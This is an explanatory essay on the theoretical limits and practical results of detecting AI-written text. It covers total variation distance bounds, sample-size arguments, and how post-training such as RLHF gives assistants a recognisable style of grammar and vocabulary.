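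An ideal base model has the lowest possible next-token loss, so it gives every token the same probability as the human text does. Documents sampled from it would have exactly the same distribution as human documents, so any detector that looked only at the wording would flag both equally often. This holds whether the model computes its probabilities by re-enacting a writer's thoughts or by rotating helices. Yudkowsky's point therefore doesn't refute the argument against detection for an ideal base model, even if "imitator" is the wrong name for it.

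Real base models do have trouble with his examples. Cao and Vempala point out that predicting token by token is equivalent to generating whole documents only if we ignore the computation required. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, which they credit to Gabriel Wu. An efficient program that writes from left to right, with no memory except the text it has written, cannot produce large numbers followed by their prime factors unless factoring turns out to be easy. A program that could insert text anywhere could do this easily by writing the factors first and then putting their product in front of them.

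When a real base model continues Yudkowsky's list with large enough numbers, its factors will usually be wrong, and anyone who multiplies them can see that the text doesn't match the human list. A model is more likely to make such detectable errors when the text is harder to predict. An assistant with a hidden scratchpad could avoid them by choosing its primes there before starting its visible answer. Few essays or letters contain a puzzle that the writer made by starting from the answer, so this kind of check would rarely help a teacher.

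Cao and Vempala also prove a result that favours the models. They consider a "distinguisher", a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, and either flags those tokens or does not. Let α be the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones. Anyone with such a program could improve the model by multiplying the probability of each flagged continuation by e^(−α), in suitably spaced passages, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the average loss by at least α²/4k per token, so if no such improvement is possible, no such distinguisher exists. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT, and distinguishers of limited size. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size.

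The formula also suggests why a real model could keep a recognisable habit. If a distinguisher reads 50 tokens and flags the model 20 percentage points more often than it flags people, correcting the model is guaranteed to lower its loss by only 0.2² ÷ 200, or 0.0002 per token in natural logarithms. That is about 0.0003 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.5 bits per token for the human text in the earlier "thanks for" example. The true reduction may be larger, but a base model could have an excellent loss and still write in a way that a detector can pick out.

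### Predicting behaviour from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to derive testable predictions about language models from the task they are trained on. They took this method from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. Their example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. A biologist would therefore expect it to have a good memory for places, and it does remember them better than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. By the same reasoning, a system that developed by predicting internet text should do best when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter.

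One of their tests used the rot-13 cipher, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Moving every letter back thirteen places decodes any message, however strange. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They substituted unlikely words to make less probable versions, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled most of the words in those versions to make the least probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes could be quite fluent. In one sentence with substituted words, it changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users".

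McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to how well the answer fits the code, multiplied by how probable the answer is as text. If the model's estimate of the fit is slightly uncertain, a familiar sentence can score higher than the correct one. The result shows that the prediction stage still affected how GPT-4 behaved as an assistant. It doesn't prove that the process is inhuman, because a person who deciphered carelessly would probably also guess at familiar words. McCoy and colleagues left the effect of post-training for future work, reasoning that the prediction stage is much longer and so probably does more to shape the model.

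Post-training has become more important since then. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It did far better than the earlier models on unusual tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens of hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

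Those scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The method holds up better than the scores, provided it considers every stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues recommend. They also suggest that a model could avoid the bias toward probable text by using ordinary computer code for some of its work. That would work for a cipher, which has one right answer, but not for a personal essay, because no program can calculate the right next sentence.

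## The theorem that detection fails as machine text approaches human text

If a base model matched human writing exactly, no detector could identify its text from the wording. Real models match it only roughly, so we need to know how much a small mismatch helps a detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform, and the limit tightens as machine text approaches human text. The theorem is correct, but it supports much less than the popular claim that detection is impossible, which rests on similar mathematics.

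### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0, where they are identical, to 1, where no text can come from both. Each possible text has a probability under each distribution, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities.

In the earlier example, people followed "so long and thanks for" with "all" 0.50 of the time, "the" 0.25 and "your" 0.25. The heavily weighted model gave these words probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The differences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and the TV is half their sum, or 0.30.

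TV also equals the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-positive rate. The best rule for detecting this model is to flag only "all", since that is the only word it uses more than people do. The rule flags 80% of the machine's texts and 50% of the human ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If half the texts come from each source, the rule is wrong 35% of the time. In *Who Wrote This?*, the mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell (2026) derives the general formula for the smallest possible error rate on an even mixture, ½(1 − TV). Better engineering can lower a detector's error rate to that limit but not below it.

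### The limit on AUROC

Most detectors give each text a score and count it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection has 1.

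Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses a graph of the detector's two rates at every threshold, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Both rates run from 0 to 1, so the graph is a square of area 1, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. Since the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, the curve can't rise above a 45-degree line that starts at height TV on the left side. The part of the square above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the area of the square gives the formula.

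For the heavily weighted model, the limit is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045, or about 0.76. Flagging "all" has an AUROC of only 0.65, and no detector can do better, because "the" and "your" are equally good evidence of a human writer. So even the best detector may fall short of the limit, but its AUROC is always at least ½ + TV/2, the AUROC of a detector that only flags or passes each text, using the best threshold.

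An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above about 0.55. Accusing someone of plagiarism calls for a stricter standard. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest a detection rate above 90% with a false-positive rate below 1%, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. A detector can therefore fail that standard even when the two distributions overlap by only about 11%.

### Estimates for GPT-2

The theorem applies to any two distributions, such as one person's essays and the output of a model trained to copy that person. It doesn't prove that models are getting closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues assume this, and they find the assumption intuitive but very hard to test, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

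They tested it in two simplified settings. They first generated artificial texts of three tokens from a random table of probabilities, so they could compute the TV exactly. They trained small neural networks of several sizes on 20,000 of these texts, and the larger networks had a smaller TV. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with WebText, the web pages it was trained on. To make the counting manageable, they divided the tokens into five roughly equal groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and estimated how often each sequence of labels occurred. The estimated TV fell as GPT-2 got larger, at every sequence length they tried.

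Replacing words with group labels can hide a difference. If "all" and "the" had the same label in the earlier example, people would use that label 75% of the time and the model 90%, and the TV would drop from 0.30 to 0.15. A larger GPT-2 might have used the five groups in more human proportions without choosing words within each group more like people do. The test also covers only base models from one family, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. It is reasonable evidence that larger GPT-2 models were closer to web text, but it is not evidence about an assistant whose later training had a different target.

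Sadasivan and colleagues have since presented their theorem more cautiously. In March 2023 they called it an impossibility result and wrote that the best possible detector might do only slightly better than chance against a sufficiently advanced imitator. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* offers a "theoretical framework" instead.

### From the training loss to the detector

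A popular argument tries to replace the assumption about models with a fact about training. Silva (2026), in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible*, presents it as a chain of uncontroversial facts, and Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, gives an academic version:

- Training lowers the KL divergence between human text and the model's text.
- TV is at most √(KL/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality.
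- No detector's accuracy can exceed ½(1 + TV) when half the texts come from a machine.

The KL divergence here uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the divergence falls to zero, the TV does too, and the best detector is no more accurate than a coin toss. Ganie also proposes a trade-off between content and style, modelled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but this analogy adds nothing to the proof.

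Silva argues that the ceiling on accuracy drops by a predictable amount each time a model doubles in size. In published estimates, the divergence shrinks as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.34. Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, each doubling lowers the ceiling on TV by 2% to 11%. Halving that ceiling would take a model about 60 times as large at the higher exponent and about 400 million times as large at the lower one.

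Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on the length of the text, because KL divergence adds up. By the chain rule that Arnon and colleagues set out, the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the human text so far. Suppose that an imaginary model is extremely close to human writing, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token:

| Length (tokens) | KL divergence of the whole text (nats) | Highest possible TV | Highest possible AUROC |
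|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, no detector could be reliable. At 1,000 tokens, the inequality allows a very good one. From 2,000 tokens, about the length of a student essay, it sets no limit. For the AUROC to stay at or below 0.70 on a 1,000-token text, the model's divergence would have to be ten times smaller, at 0.0001 nats per token.

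Sampling settings alone can cause a much larger divergence. If a model has learned the human shares in the "thanks for" example perfectly, but a company samples from it at a temperature of 0.5, the divergence at that token is 0.059 nats. Most tokens leave less room for choice, but if every token were like this one, Pinsker's inequality would set no limit on detection for texts of 34 tokens or more.

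All these figures are upper limits that detectors may not reach. If one human text in a hundred were the same legal notice, and a model gave this notice a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ but otherwise matched human writing perfectly, the notice alone would produce a divergence of about 1.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality would then allow a TV of up to 0.74, but the actual TV would be 0.01, and no detector could have an AUROC above 0.51. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that detection is possible, and long texts may still be detectable when the divergence is small.

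Cao and Vempala derive a similar ceiling for a program that reads only k tokens of a model's continuation of a human text. Its average advantage is at most √(k × divergence per token ÷ 2), however long the document is, so the 100-token limit applies to someone who judges a 100-token extract from a novel. They also prove that a model of a certain size is sufficient to keep the advantage below a given level. Halving that level multiplies the size by 16, and their bound on the model's running time grows at least exponentially with k. A real model may need less than their proof requires.

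### Longer texts and repeated samples

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020), a paper from Salesforce, connects a model's loss with how detectable its text is. A model with a lower loss is harder to detect, but if the divergence per token (KL) stays fixed, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses shrinks exponentially with length, roughly as e^(−n × KL) for n tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, every further 1,000 tokens would eventually divide that share by about 2.7. The simplest version of the result treats tokens as independent, which makes detection easier than it is for real prose.

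Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, also at the University of Maryland, wrote the best-known reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They argue that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples, unless the distributions of human and machine text are identical. They give the example of a Twitter account that might be a bot, where one post may reveal very little but an investigator can collect hundreds.

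The proof relies on counting. If the TV for one text is δ, there is a set of texts that a human text falls in with some probability p and a machine text with probability p + δ. Of n independent texts from the same source, about pn will fall in the set if people wrote them, and about (p + δ)n if the machine did. A detector can flag the whole collection as machine text if the count is more than halfway from pn to (p + δ)n. Its chance of a mistake is then at most e^(−nδ²/2), whichever source the texts came from.

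From this, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed is of the order of:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC))

For a δ of 0.1, a detector that sees one text can have an AUROC of at most 0.60. By the more exact formula in the proof, it needs about 300 texts to reach 0.9. But the proof assumes that the best detector always reaches Sadasivan's limit, which it doesn't in the "thanks for" example. Using the guaranteed value of ½ + TV/2 instead raises the number to about 460. The main result still holds: the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of δ.

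Silva objects that the advantage from several texts grows at most with the square root of their number, so detecting a tiny difference would require an astronomical number of texts. This is consistent with the formula, and the two sides disagree mainly about the size of δ. If δ is 0.1, a few hundred posts are enough, which many accounts have, but if δ is 0.01, about 46,000 are needed. A teacher with one essay can't collect more samples in either case, though a longer essay may contain more evidence.

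Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their argument on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs, and machine continuations of both. Three detectors, two from OpenAI and one called ZeroGPT, improved from an AUROC of about 0.5 to about 0.9 as they received more text. In another experiment, the researchers gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because doubling the evidence would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the scores followed normal distributions. Pairing the texts may also have helped by creating many more training examples.

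Their estimates for the best possible detector are less convincing. They compared the word sequences in human and machine passages, and calculated that the highest possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. But they had only about 500 passages of each kind from each collection, so most six-word sequences would appear only once. Even two sets of human passages would look very different by this measure, because counting rare sequences in a small sample can make the TV look too large. Grouping tokens can have the opposite effect.

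#### Evidence within a single text

The sentences of one essay aren't independent, because they have the same subject and author. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for texts that divide into independent topics. They use ρ for how strongly each sentence depends on earlier ones in its topic, and the number of sentences needed for detection increases with ρ and with the length of the topics. If each topic has ten sentences, and ρ and δ are both 0.1, one term in their formula is 1.8 times the number of sentences in the text, so no text is long enough to satisfy the formula. A detector could treat each topic as one sample instead, but it might then need about 460 topics rather than 460 sentences.

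A difference between people and a model may also appear only once in a text. For example, people might write half their documents in British spelling and half in American, while a model writes 60% in British spelling and otherwise writes exactly as people do. Once a reader has identified the spelling, the rest of the document gives no further evidence. The TV is 0.1 whether the document has one page or a thousand, although a large collection of separate documents would reveal the model's preference. Schnell makes the general point that more text can't make the best detector worse, but that the detector's error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how the sources differ.

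Measurements on assistants suggest that some differences recur. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens from two small assistants, with the false-positive rate set at 5%. Binoculars, a detector that compares a text's perplexity under two related models, caught 11% of machine passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. A simpler score, based on the probability GPT-2 assigns to each token, caught 4% at 10 tokens and 36% at 200.

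Janga and Zhan also derive a formula for scores that average over tokens. The length needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference per token, so halving the difference quadruples the length. They estimate that the simpler score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages. This is a rough guess, because they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, and the averages that the formula treats as constant changed with length.

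Machine text is harder to detect when parts of it are human-like. According to the theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the difference a detector can use shrinks in proportion to the human-like share. If half of a text is human-like, the difference halves and the detector needs four times as much text. If nine-tenths is human-like, it needs a hundred times as much. A person who rewrites most of a chatbot's draft could therefore make detection impractical, though still possible in theory.

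In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved, without assuming independence, that as a machine text gets longer, the logarithm of its perplexity, measured by the model that wrote it, must approach the average entropy of that model's predictions. Only a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts satisfy this condition. A long essay that clearly fails this test is very unlikely to have come from that model, which might help someone suspected of using it. Passing doesn't prove machine authorship, because a person could also write a text that passes. The test would also be hard to apply to an assistant, because its predictions depend on a prompt that the examiner usually doesn't have.

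### Certainty and the variety of human writing

Goedecke asserts that machine authorship can't be proved, and Schnell derives this from Bayes' rule. The argument doesn't depend on models becoming more human. However strongly a text's style suggests a machine, the probability that a machine wrote it can reach 1 only if no person could have written it. Schnell calls that an "audacious claim" to make about ordinary prose.

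Evidence can still be very strong without being conclusive. Suppose "all" follows 200 of the 300 uses of "so long and thanks for" in the earlier example. Each "all" is 4/3 as probable from a perfect model sampled at a temperature of 0.5 as from people, and each of the other words is 2/3 as probable. The likelihood ratio over all 300 uses is therefore (4/3)²⁰⁰ × (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 24 million in favour of the model. How sure we should be also depends on how common machine text is, but it would have to be extremely rare for much doubt to remain.

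That calculation compares the model with people in general. Someone who habitually writes "all" two-thirds of the time would produce the same pattern as the model, and the likelihood ratio for that person would be 1. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild sitting an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist working in a second language all write very differently. Machine writing has no single distribution either, since a model's output depends on its version, instructions and sampling settings. A general-purpose detector has to work for many combinations of writer and model, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

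This matters most when a reader has to judge one person, because a model can be quite unlike the average writer and still be close to a particular one. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university marker generally doesn't know how the individual student writes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine essays, and the TV between one student's writing and the machine's is only 0.3. The share of machine essays it flags can't exceed the share of that student's own essays it flags by more than 30 percentage points, so it must flag at least 50% of the student's own essays. For another student, with a TV of 0.95, it might flag none. Garland concludes that any useful detector that judges a single text by its wording must make some false accusations, whatever the quality of the model.

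Detection can be easier in a narrower setting. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate admissions. They reported that the detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native English writers. The variety of human writing therefore limits how widely we can apply a detector, but it doesn't rule out an accurate detector for a known population and task.

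Schnell sees no contradiction between the results of Sadasivan and Chakraborty. Sadasivan's theorem concerns what happens as the distributions get closer, and Chakraborty's concerns how much evidence a remaining difference can provide. Neither theorem, nor the popular argument, establishes how large the difference is for the assistants people use. Ganie calls perfect detection "mathematically impossible" in the paper's title, but makes this conditional on the machine's distribution converging on the human one. Silva likewise calls convergence an "empirically supported assumption" in the abstract of the full paper. Style can't prove machine authorship, but it can still provide strong evidence unless the total variation distance is small for texts of the relevant length. Only comparing a model's writing with people's can show whether that distance is small.

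## Base models and assistants: how later training changes the writing

Next-token training brings a model's writing closer to people's, but the assistants people use have had further training, called post-training, with other aims. Researchers can measure the effect of post-training because companies such as Meta release versions of some models from before and after it.

### What developers want from an assistant

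In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described how they turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They therefore called next-token training misaligned, meaning that it aims at something other than what users want.

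People hired to judge answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but lacked the later training. Larger models usually predict text better, so the model they preferred was probably worse at predicting it.

The judges gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7. They also recorded whether it failed to follow the instruction, ignored a constraint, made things up, gave harmful advice, or contained sexual or violent content. They were not asked to record whether it read like a person's writing, although sounding human may have raised its overall score.

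OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the others as harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It quotes OpenAI's explanation that faithfulness means "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it said its goal was models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers".

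None of these aims is to resemble a human writer. Anthropic comes closer to wanting a human-like model. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, uses words normally reserved for people, like "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because its training includes human text, and thinks that some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable". But these are qualities of character, and a model can give wise advice in a format, such as bullet points, that doesn't resemble a person's writing.

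### Training with rewards

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the model being trained, InstructGPT, answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted InstructGPT's weights to raise the scores.

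The example answers were human writing for the model to copy, but they came from only a few dozen people, all trying to be helpful. In the reward stage, an answer's score doesn't depend on whether any person would have written it.

A reward model is only an estimate of what people like. A program that pursues its scores hard enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Leaving out some details, training looks for the model that maximises:

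average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the same measure as before, here calculated with natural logarithms and averaged over the new model's own answers. For InstructGPT, the starting model was the version trained on example answers, so the penalty kept the new model near that version rather than the original GPT-3.

They also mixed more next-token training on web text into the reward stage, because training on the rewards had made the model worse at several standard language tests. They used this human text to preserve the model's abilities, not to make its answers pass as a person's.

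The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, call it p\*. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives:

reward = β × ln(p\* ÷ starting probability) + β × ln Z

If we put this into the quantity that training maximises, the starting probabilities cancel and leave:

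β × ln Z − β × KL(new model ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every new model. The divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the new model equals p\*, so no other model does better. The solution has the same form as the earlier rule for natural selection, with exp(reward ÷ β) as the payoff and Z as the average payoff.

### How a rare style becomes common

Suppose that 1% of human answers to some kind of question end by restating their main point. For simplicity, suppose also that training starts from a base model that matches human writing exactly, so 1% of its answers do this too. The reward model scores these answers higher than the rest by a fixed amount, and no other difference affects the score.

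An advantage of 5β makes each answer in this style about 148 (e⁵) times as probable relative to the rest. The odds of an answer in this style rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, so the style's share of answers grows from 1% to about 60%.

| Reward advantage | Multiplier | Share of the model's answers in the style | How much likelier the style is from the model than from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | Equally likely |
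| 1β | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 times |
| 5β | 148 | 60% | 60 times |
| 10β | 22,026 | 99.6% | About 100 times |

A person could still write any of these answers, because the formula only multiplies probabilities, and an answer that no person would ever give keeps a probability of zero. The answers in the style also keep the same frequencies relative to one another as they have among people. But the style is strong evidence that a machine wrote the answer. At an advantage of 10β, a detector that flagged every answer in the style would catch 99.6% of the machine's answers and wrongly flag 1% of people's.

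An answer in the model's style has a 99% chance of being machine-written if the model writes half of all answers, but only about a 50% chance if it writes one in a hundred.

The reward advantage can come from a weak preference. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If β is 0.1, a style gets an advantage of 5β when judges choose it in 62% of comparisons, and 10β when they choose it in 73%. If β is 0.02, 52.5% and 55% are enough. A preference too slight to notice in a few comparisons can therefore lead the model to use the style in nearly everything it writes.

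The penalty is surprisingly weak. For a model that always wrote in the 1% style, it would be β times ln 100 (4.6 nats) per answer, regardless of length. In a 500-token answer, the divergence would be only about 0.009 nats per token.

The penalty is small because it is averaged over the new model's own answers. It grows large when the new model writes something the starting model would almost never write, but stays small when the new model leaves out most of what people write. Next-token training averages its loss over human text instead, so a base model that gave no probability to the other 99% of answers would have an infinite loss. We should therefore expect next-token training to preserve the variety of human writing and reward training to reduce it.

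Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and reward models respond to many features at once. The example shows that a recognisable style can arise without any failure to write like a person, but experiments are needed to show whether post-training has had this effect.

### Detector scores before and after post-training

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared the two versions of Llama-3-8B, an openly released model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They took 256 human-written passages from sources such as news articles, books, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts, and kept only the first sentence of each. Both versions continued each sentence, and two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, scored the continuations without the human sentence. The table gives the average probability that each detector assigned to a human author:

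| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Assistant | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are average scores, not the share of texts that each detector passed as human. The gap is still very large. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, and when a machine wrote the opening sentence. Continuations of human sentences looked slightly more human than continuations of machine-written ones.

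Lin attributes the assistant voice to low-temperature sampling and to the long instructions that companies place before a user's request. Xu and colleagues report a temperature of 1 for all their runs and ran these models on their own machines, so neither factor explains the gap between the two versions. Both may still add to the effect in commercial products.

Xu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by giving the assistant versions more plain next-token training on a collection of educational web pages. The models' continuations regained much of their human appearance. This suggests that the detectors were not responding to something all machine-written text has in common, because the extra training would then have made little difference. The researchers also found that a base model lightly trained as a rewriter could make machine-written passages look more human to both detectors,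 though the passages gradually lost some of their meaning.

The main comparison is limited because it used models with 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. It also had them continue a stranger's opening sentence, which is not what most people ask of an assistant.

#### Detectability at each stage

Xu and Zubiaga (2025) studied the stages of post-training separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*. They compared Llama-7B, an older base model, with a version trained on example answers and a version that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of reward training used for InstructGPT. The two tasks were following general instructions and answering questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where many answers contain code.

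They used GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on another language model's next-token probabilities and needs no labelled examples. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Task and detector | Base model | After example answers | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
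| Questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

When the model was given instructions, each stage of post-training made its text easier to detect and its answers more useful. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model about 1% of the time before post-training, 9% after training on example answers and 21% after training with rewards. If "better" means more useful, these results contradict the claim that a better model's text shows fewer signs of being written by a machine.

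Style may not explain all of the rise in detection, because the answers also got longer. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model gave one short sentence about sandy soil, while the final version also covered acidity, compost, watering and sunlight. Both detectors generally did better on longer answers, and GPTZero doesn't score text under 150 characters. The human texts were also a poor match, since they were experts' answers to biomedical questions. But the same human texts were used for all three versions, so that mismatch alone can't explain the rise.

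Stack Exchange questions gave a different pattern. Fast-DetectGPT did best on the base model and somewhat worse after each stage, while GPTZero ended about where it began. With 100 texts of each kind, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so some changes may be chance, but a score of 0.91 for a base model is far above what guessing would give. Post-training doesn't make every kind of text easier to detect, and base-model text isn't always hard to detect.

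### Grammar and vocabulary

A detector's score doesn't show which features of a text produced it. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured such features directly in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the result with the author's own second passage.

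They tested base and assistant versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini. They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe varieties of English, from average word length to types of clause. The assistants had strong habits even though the researchers had asked them to match a sample:

- GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. "She crossed the yard, carrying two buckets" contains one.
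- It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", 2.1 times as often.
- It used a "that" clause as the subject of a sentence 2.6 times as often.
- It used passives that don't mention who did something, such as "the window was broken", about half as often.

These habits produce dense prose full of nouns, which suits a report better than a conversation. The base versions of Llama 3 used most of the features at rates much closer to people's. The base and later-trained versions had learned from the same kind of web text, so the training text doesn't explain the difference. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that it comes from the later training.

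Vocabulary showed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. It also used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people. People use "tapestry" mostly in certain kinds of fiction and seldom in news reports. By the formula for reward training, an advantage of 5β would make a rare word about 150 times as common. We can't tell whether rewards were responsible here, because OpenAI hasn't released the base version of GPT-4o.

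The Llama base models overused quite different words. The 8-billion-parameter version used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it wrote the name 308 times in a single passage. Getting stuck in a loop like this reveals that a machine wrote the text, but it is a fault rather than a consistent style.

Larger models didn't write more like people than smaller ones did. The versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters had mostly the same stylistic features, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Sadasivan and colleagues had estimated that GPT-2's text became more like human text as the model grew, but this apparently doesn't reliably hold for later models, at least for the features Biber listed.

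These models date from 2024, but studies from 2026 describe similar patterns. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as people's own essays, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives.

Models show these habits even when told to make minimal edits. They still increased a text's adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut its pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas human editors typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. A person's own essay can therefore pick up the assistant style from a light correction. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports that people use a larger stock of words and phrases than models do, and vary their phrases more.

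### Why assistants sound alike

Goedecke suggested that reward and safety tuning push all the strong models towards the same tone. The comparisons of Llama's two versions support the idea that post-training changes the tone, but the models only partly share it. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to sort passages into seven groups, one for people and one for each of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It could usually tell GPT-4o from Llama. Both assistants favour participial clauses and nominalizations, but GPT-4o uses words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people do, while Llama uses them less.

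Models could share these habits because the people who judge their answers have similar tastes. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The analysis found that voters strongly preferred headings, lists and bold text. Companies that train on preferences like these will tend to get models that format their answers in the same way.

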